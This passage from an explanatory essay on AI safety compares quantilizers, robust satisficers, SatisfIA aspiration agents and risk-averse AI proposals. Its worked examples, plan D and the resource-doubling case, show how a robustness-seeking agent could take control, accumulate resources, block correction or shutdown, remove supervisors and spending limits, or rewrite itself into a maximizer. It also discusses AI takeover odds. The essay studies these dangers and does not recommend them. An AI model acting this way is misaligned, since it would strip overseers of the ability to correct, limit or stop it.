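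Another method related to quantilization, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is drawn, so best-of-n raises its probability by a factor of at most n. Taylor's argument therefore limits the expected hidden cost to n·k, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Under that limit, the quantilizer gets a slightly higher average score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 averages about 0.91 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95.

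*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models (2025)* studies the point at which stronger selection of this kind starts to reduce the true reward. In a toy example, its algorithm found this point exactly for two selection methods, one of which draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. That would be a principled way to set q, but the example's true reward is a known formula. Designers who don't know the true reward still have to guess how much hidden cost there might be.

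### Repeated choices

Taylor's limit applies to a single decision. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the factor of 1/q can multiply with each decision.

Suppose that every hour the grid agent moves a safety threshold up or down by one notch, and that human operators would move it up and down equally often. One move is harmless, but 20 upward moves in a row cause a blackout. The operators would do this by chance about once in a million 20-hour periods. If upward moves always score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer that makes a separate decision each hour will always move the threshold up and cause a blackout within 20 hours. It is twice as likely as the operators to make each upward move, and over 20 moves that factor compounds to 2^20.

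The agent could instead rank complete 20-hour schedules and sample from the top half. The probability of a blackout would then be at most two in a million. But this agent would achieve much less, since the schedules in the top half contain only about 12 upward moves on average. Part of the apparent gain from hour-by-hour quantilization comes from combinations of actions that the base distribution would almost never produce.

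If the decisions are independent and their hidden harms add up, the limit on total harm stays at 1/q times the base distribution's total. To rely on this limit, designers would have to be sure that no harm depends on a combination of actions, which is hard to believe for an agent that works on one system for weeks.

Training can multiply the factor as well. In rejection sampling, the candidate answers come from the current model. If developers keep the top 10%, train on them and repeat this twice more, each time sampling from the newly trained model, the final model could produce some answers 1,000 times as often as the original did. Each round looks like a cautious 0.1-quantilizer, but after three rounds the limit on hidden cost is 1,000 times k.

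### Building a quantilizer

For short answers, an approximate quantilizer is easy to build. The agent can draw from the base distribution until an option reaches the target, which takes 1/q draws on average. This is Simon's rule of accepting the first satisfactory option, with the options drawn at random from a trusted source.

Long tasks are much harder because each draw is a complete course of action, which the agent has to simulate or evaluate before taking any of it. A q of one in a million would require about a million draws. A more capable agent would search directly for high-scoring plans, but then it would no longer be sampling from the base distribution, so the limit on hidden cost would no longer hold. Designers could train a second model to detect when the agent takes some kinds of action much more often than people do, but it would catch only the differences it had learned to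 recognize.

In a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one of the proposal's writers called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

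## Would an agent that maximizes robustness stay modest?

An info-gap agent can search directly for the plan that tolerates the most error. It doesn't need a trusted source to sample from, which makes it easier to build than a quantilizer for long tasks. But the plan it finds may not be modest. The agent aims for a limited result, then maximizes its assurance of getting it, and it can often become surer by controlling more resources and keeping other people from interfering.

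An agent that has to paint one car pink can keep spare paint in case of a spill and lock the garage against vandals. The owner might also change their mind about the color, or somebody might switch the agent off before it finishes. In the agent's model these are just more ways to miss the target, so a plan that prevents them is more robust.

### A plan to secure the target

Suppose the agent choosing between plans A, B and C thinks of a new plan D (replacing the plan D of earlier sections), which is to secure control of everything that could go wrong and then do the task. Taking control uses time and effort, so plan D is worth 80 under the nominal model, compared with 100 for plan A. But once the agent has control, little can upset its plans, so each unit of error lowers plan D's value by only 1.

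| Plan | Estimated value | Sensitivity | Robustness at target 90 | At target 70 | At target 60 | At target 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | **0.25** | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| B | 80 | 15 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| D | 80 | 1 | 0 | **10** | **20** | **40** |

Plan D is the most robust plan at every target below about 79.5, and its lead grows as the target falls. An agent that maximizes estimated value would still choose plan A. If designers lowered the target from 90 to 40, hoping to make a robustness-maximizing agent less ambitious, the agent would switch from plan A to plan D instead of plan C.

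Other cautious rules do no better. The fragility rule selects plan D at every target up to 80, because D is the plan least sensitive to error. Maximin selects plan D if the error could exceed about half a unit. Even an expected-value maximizer would switch to plan D if it expected errors to take at least 20 points more from plan A than from plan D.

Plan D is extreme, but an agent can also increase its robustness in small steps. Suppose it starts from plan B, and each doubling of its resources halves the plan's sensitivity and lowers its estimated value by one point. At a target of 60, plan B's estimated value is 20 points above the target. Another doubling raises robustness as long as this margin is more than 2 points, so the agent doubles its resources 18 times and ends with about 260,000 times what it started with. At a target of 40, it doubles them 38 times and ends with about a million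 times more than it would at a target of 60. If each doubling reduced sensitivity by only 10%, the agent would still double its resources 10 times at a target of 60 and 30 times at a target of 40.

An agent that maximizes estimated value would make none of these doublings, because each one lowers the estimate. The robust satisficer can give up estimated value for security as long as the estimate doesn't fall below its target, so a lower target lets it give up more. These figures assume that using resources barely reduces the agent's score. With a larger penalty, the agent would stop sooner.

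### What the base distribution contributes

Now suppose that people in the agent's position choose plan A 10% of the time, plan B 30%, plan C 59.9% and plan D 0.1%. If the target is 70, a quantilizer samples from plans A, B and D in proportion to these figures, so it chooses plan D with probability 0.001/0.401, or about 0.25%. If the target falls to 60, plan C also qualifies and the probability of choosing plan D drops to 0.1%.

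Random sampling makes plan D unlikely only because people rarely do anything like it, so it is rare in the base distribution. If all four plans were equally common, the same quantilizer would choose plan D one time in three at a target of 70.

The earlier derivation of the quantilizer as a robust satisficer defined an action's sensitivity as one divided by its base probability, which gives plan D a sensitivity of 1,000 instead of 1. The figure of 1 reflects how much plan D's result depends on facts about the world that the agent may have wrong, while the figure of 1,000 reflects how much harm the plan might do that the score fails to count.

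Taking control protects the agent against surprises in the world, but it does not make the agent's objective more accurate. If the main reason for restraint is ignorance about the value of actions, an agent that allows only for surprises guards against the wrong kind of error. Designers could correct this by raising plan D's sensitivity above 15, which would make it less robust than plan B at every target because the two plans have the same estimated value. But the designers would need to know which plans should have a higher sensitivity.

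### Will a satisficer remain one?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the problem of bounded goals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the example of an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips. Like the car-painting agent, this AI can always become slightly more certain that it has succeeded.

Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that even an agent with no interest in extra certainty may not stay modest. Armstrong's satisficer is content with a set level of expected utility. If it needs an expected nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But a maximizer's choices produce at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, unless other agents penalize it for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer can rewrite its own code, it may find it easier to turn itself into a maximizer than to work out a complicated plan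 of its own.

Readers objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its target has no reason to change. One of them, BruceyB, described a case where a satisficer does have one. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. She would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

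If Sally needed only 8.5 paperclips, a plain satisficing rule would let her stay as she is. A robust satisficer would still rewrite herself, assuming both options were equally sensitive to error, because that would leave her half a paperclip to spare. Likewise, all four plans meet a target of 60, so plain satisficing allows any of them, but robust satisficing requires plan D.

Another reader suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and could fail, while people might agree to modest requests. In that case plan D's sensitivity would be much higher than 1. This is a good reply for agents that people can easily stop, but it gets weaker as agents become more capable. It also doesn't apply to small steps that nobody opposes, such as reserving more computing power than a task needs.

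### How general is the tendency?

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result that covers maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers. Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, where the player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order gives six goals.

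A maximizer stays alive under four of the six goals. A satisficer that needs a value of at least 3 and picks at random from the outcomes that qualify is never more likely to die than to survive. Under two of the goals, only the fruits qualify, so it certainly survives. Under the other four, death and one fruit qualify, so it has an even chance of surviving.

Averaged over the six goals, each agent survives two-thirds of the time, and so does an agent that ignores the values and picks one of the three outcomes at random. In this example, agents tend to survive because of how many outcomes require survival, not because they are ambitious. The random agent must still be able to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

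The general theorem applies when a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set. A copy means that swapping some outcomes turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, without changing the full range of options. Reassigning any goal's values among the outcomes produces different versions of that goal, and at least n times as many versions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. If staying in power keeps many more outcomes available, most versions of a goal will therefore favor staying in power.

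The theorem counts every reassignment equally, but training might produce goals that are far from typical. It also assumes that the satisficer chooses uniformly among acceptable options, and that the quantilizer's base distribution gives every option the same probability. If the base distribution came from human behavior, swapping the values of two outcomes would not swap their base probabilities, so the proof would not apply. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. They list exceptions, including agents whose goals match human interests and agents whose decisions do not change when someone gives them a different goal.

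They expect the tendency to strengthen as agents become more capable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explored too poorly to find the exit from the first room, so it stayed there whatever the reward for collecting items. A better explorer can go after items in other rooms.

The theorem does not directly cover robust satisficing, because it applies to rules that depend only on the expected utility of each option, and robustness also depends on sensitivity. But a robust satisficer could favor control even without this numerical advantage. If control makes results more predictable whatever the agent wants, plan D will have low sensitivity under almost any goal.

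### Can a target make a flawed objective safe?

The theorem from Marklund and colleagues, about the information needed to stop a capable maximizer from causing catastrophe, covers any proxy objective that depends only on outcomes. One such objective scores outcomes 1 if they reach a target and 0 otherwise, and an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the target maximizes this score. Converting a graded score to pass or fail cannot add information about what the designers want. The paper does not discuss targets, but its theorem therefore implies that setting one does not remove the danger from this kind of agent.

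The information required is the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers must describe. For the electricity-grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes. Any particular outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designers might need to describe millions or billions.

Marklund and colleagues analyze a different kind of limit on optimization, a penalty based on the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a base policy. This penalty restricts how far the agent's behavior can depart from the base policy, whereas a target restricts only the result the agent aims for.

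A theorem from Cross and colleagues is more encouraging about "good enough". In a world with finitely many states, if the designers consider no state perfect, an agent's values can be catastrophic even if they are wrong about just one state. But if the designers consider some states perfect and the designers' values take at least three levels, the agent's values can be catastrophic only if they are wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. In a world of 1,000 states, 300 of them perfect, that means at least 301 errors. An agent therefore has to be wrong about more states to fail designers completely if they would be fully content with many different outcomes.

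However, Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic only if every kind of sufficiently powerful optimizer would reach the worst result by pursuing them. Suppose the agent is right about 999 of the states but gives one disastrous state the top score, tying it with the 300 perfect ones. An agent that chooses at random among the top-scoring states will pick the disaster one time in 301. An agent that breaks the tie by choosing the state it can most reliably secure might pick it every time. A disastrous state could well be the easiest to secure, perhaps because nobody would be left to change it.

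### Harms outside the model

A robustness guarantee covers only the results and errors that the analyst includes. Suppose plan D does 100 units of harm by taking decisions away from people, but the performance formula does not count this harm. At a target of 60, the plan's calculated robustness is still 20. The plan's true value is −20, even if the nominal model is right about everything else.

Allowing for larger errors does not reveal the problem, because it only adds more extreme values of the quantities already in the model. For example, an engineer who allows for any load on a beam still doesn't learn what a fire would do to it.

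If designers added the same allowance for unknown harm to every plan's sensitivity, plan D would still be more robust than plan B at every target below 80. To change that ranking, they would have to add a larger allowance for plan D than for plan B, perhaps because plan D is unusual or gives the agent a lot of power.

People can often correct an omission once they notice it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy objective as the agent works, using feedback from the designers and questions from the agent. But a robust satisficer with a fixed target would have a reason to prevent any correction that might stop it from reaching the target.

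### Stopping at enough robustness

One remedy is to set a required level of robustness and give no credit for exceeding it. At a target of 60 and a required robustness of 1, plans A, B and D all qualify. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer plan D, but can still choose it.

The designers therefore need a rule for choosing among the qualifying plans. Choosing at random would select plan D one time in three. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value would select plan A. Sampling in proportion to how often people choose each plan would select plan D about 0.25% of the time, but this requires a base distribution, as a quantilizer does.

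The required level also has to be low enough for a modest plan to meet. If it were 1.4 instead of 1, plan D would be the only plan to qualify at a target of 60. Lowering the target to 40 would let all four plans qualify again. With a cap on robustness, a lower target can help keep the agent modest, though the designers have to choose both numbers.

An agent might also keep trying to become more certain that it had reached the required level. A reader of Forethought's newsletter described an AI that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources checking that it measured the result correctly. A cap on robustness does not prevent this unless the designers also limit how much the agent can check.

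### Restricting side effects and means

Designers can include limits on side effects in the performance requirement. If the requirement said that people must remain able to switch the agent off, plan D would fail it, however reliably it achieved the rest of the task. The designers would need to identify each side effect they wanted to limit, measure it and decide how much to accept.

An agent has less reason to take control when such a requirement covers only its own actions. An agent that must ensure a river stays clean can gain assurance by controlling everyone who might pollute it, but other people's behavior is irrelevant to an agent required only not to pollute the river. The narrower requirement may leave loopholes, though, such as persuading someone else to do the polluting.

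Designers can also limit the agent's means, including its budget, permissions and access to other systems. In the doubling example, a limit of 16 times the starting resources would stop the agent after four doublings at either target. Such a limit works whatever decision rule the agent follows, provided somebody outside the agent can enforce it. The designers have to find the ways the agent could get around it, and they give up some of what a less restricted agent could achieve.

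Robust satisficing makes it more important to enforce the restrictions on an agent. If a spending limit or a human supervisor might prevent the agent from reaching its target, removing that obstacle increases robustness, so designers cannot assume that an agent with an easy target will leave its restrictions alone.

### Aiming for a set value

SatisfIA, a research project by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, develops agents that try to meet an aspiration set by their designers rather than maximize any measure of how the world turns out. In the simplest version, the aspiration is a number that the agent's expected total reward should equal, so a total above it is no better than one below it.

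The agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. It can meet its aspiration if that aspiration lies between the highest and lowest totals for the starting state. At each step, the agent picks one action suited to an aspiration no higher than its current one and another suited to an aspiration at least as high. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average match its current aspiration. When it sees the result, it rescales its aspiration to fit the new state.

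In SatisfIA's example, an agent goes to the market to buy either three apples or six. Walking always gets it there in time, while public transportation does so with probability 2/3. Suppose the agent's aspiration is three apples and it takes public transportation, which gives an expected total between two and four. Three is halfway between two and four, so on arrival the agent sets its new aspiration halfway between three and six, at 4.5. It then buys three or six apples with equal probability. It brings home an average of 4.5 apples two-thirds of the time and none otherwise, so its overall average is three.

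The agent could also have walked and bought three apples. Usually many policies meet an aspiration, so designers can use other criteria to choose among them, such as how much a policy changes the environment or how unusual it is. Designers have to supply these criteria as well as the aspiration, because a target for the average does not by itself prevent extreme results. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could randomize between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming.

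An aspiration removes plan D's special advantage, because greater assurance does not bring the expected total closer to the set value. But some ways of choosing among policies could restore that advantage. For example, SatisfIA considers reducing the variability of the total, which an agent could do by taking control.

In *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (updated in 2024), Heitzig says designers should also set the desired probability of success well below 100%, so the agent does not try to maximize it. If they ask for exactly 95%, an agent that could always succeed would have to fail on purpose one time in 20. SatisfIA also allows a range of acceptable values, which gives the agent more freedom.

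The proof that the algorithm meets its aspiration assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. If public transportation reached the market in time on only one-third of trips, the shopping agent would average 1.5 apples instead of three. Robust satisficing is meant to protect against this kind of error, so designers who choose aspirations give up that protection. SatisfIA also requires a decision algorithm that people write and that training cannot change. This rules out systems in which a single neural network learns both what to expect and what to do.

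The apple example illustrates the algorithm but does not test whether capable agents would behave safely. Heitzig's agenda included tests in standard simulated environments and, later, in simulations of autonomous vehicles.

One commenter on Heitzig's agenda argued that the real problem is the mismatch between an agent's goals and ours, because power is useful for almost any goal. Heitzig replied that no formal argument had shown that non-maximizers would seek power as often as maximizers do. Turner and Tadepalli partly provide such an argument. Their theorem seems to cover an agent that chooses at random among all the options with the right expected value, but not one that uses separate safety criteria. Heitzig agrees that avoiding maximization is not enough to make AI safe, and wants to prevent any agent from acquiring too much power.

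### Risk aversion

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Its example utility function for wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Utility can never exceed 1, and $394 gives about 98% of that maximum. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the world and gets nothing if it fails. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it $394, it will cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand an enormous payment.

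An agent that maximizes robustness resembles a satisficer that needs a few hundred dollars and maximizes its chance of getting them, and it has the same weakness. If it is 99% sure a takeover would succeed and 98% sure people would pay it, no payment is large enough to make it cooperate. Forethought accepts this and aims the proposal at AI systems that are less sure a takeover would succeed.

The proposal keeps the preference for assurance but makes cooperation the surer option. In the four-plan example, people would have to make plan C more reliable or plan D less so. At a target of 40, plan C's sensitivity would have to fall from 5 to below 0.5 for plan C to be more robust than plan D. Forethought suggests that people build trust through a long record of actual payments and legally binding commitments. Monitoring would also make a takeover less certain to succeed.

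More risk aversion is not always safer. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of receiving $394. Similarly, lowering a robust satisficer's target makes the agent want less but can make it more willing to misbehave to be surer of success.

The AI may also care about more than its payments. If it wants paperclips, the long-run effects of cooperating could be hard to predict, while a successful takeover would make the number of paperclips more certain. Forethought calculates that this gives the AI only a very small extra reason to rebel, which slightly higher payments would outweigh. Forethought is more concerned about a risk-averse AI that aims to maximize human welfare. Such an AI might disobey any instruction that added even a tiny risk of a terrible future, or try to drive humanity extinct to prevent such a future.

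Designers would have to choose a degree of risk aversion, make credible offers and train the AI to respond to them as intended. The degree doesn't have to be precise. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the payment in the first example rises to $3.94 million, which could still be worth paying for a very capable system. Training is harder, because designers can offer only small gambles and have to hope that the AI will treat a chance to take over the world the same way. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models trained on low stakes remained substantially, though not perfectly, risk-averse when the stakes were astronomical, but nobody can safely run the same test with a real opportunity to take over.
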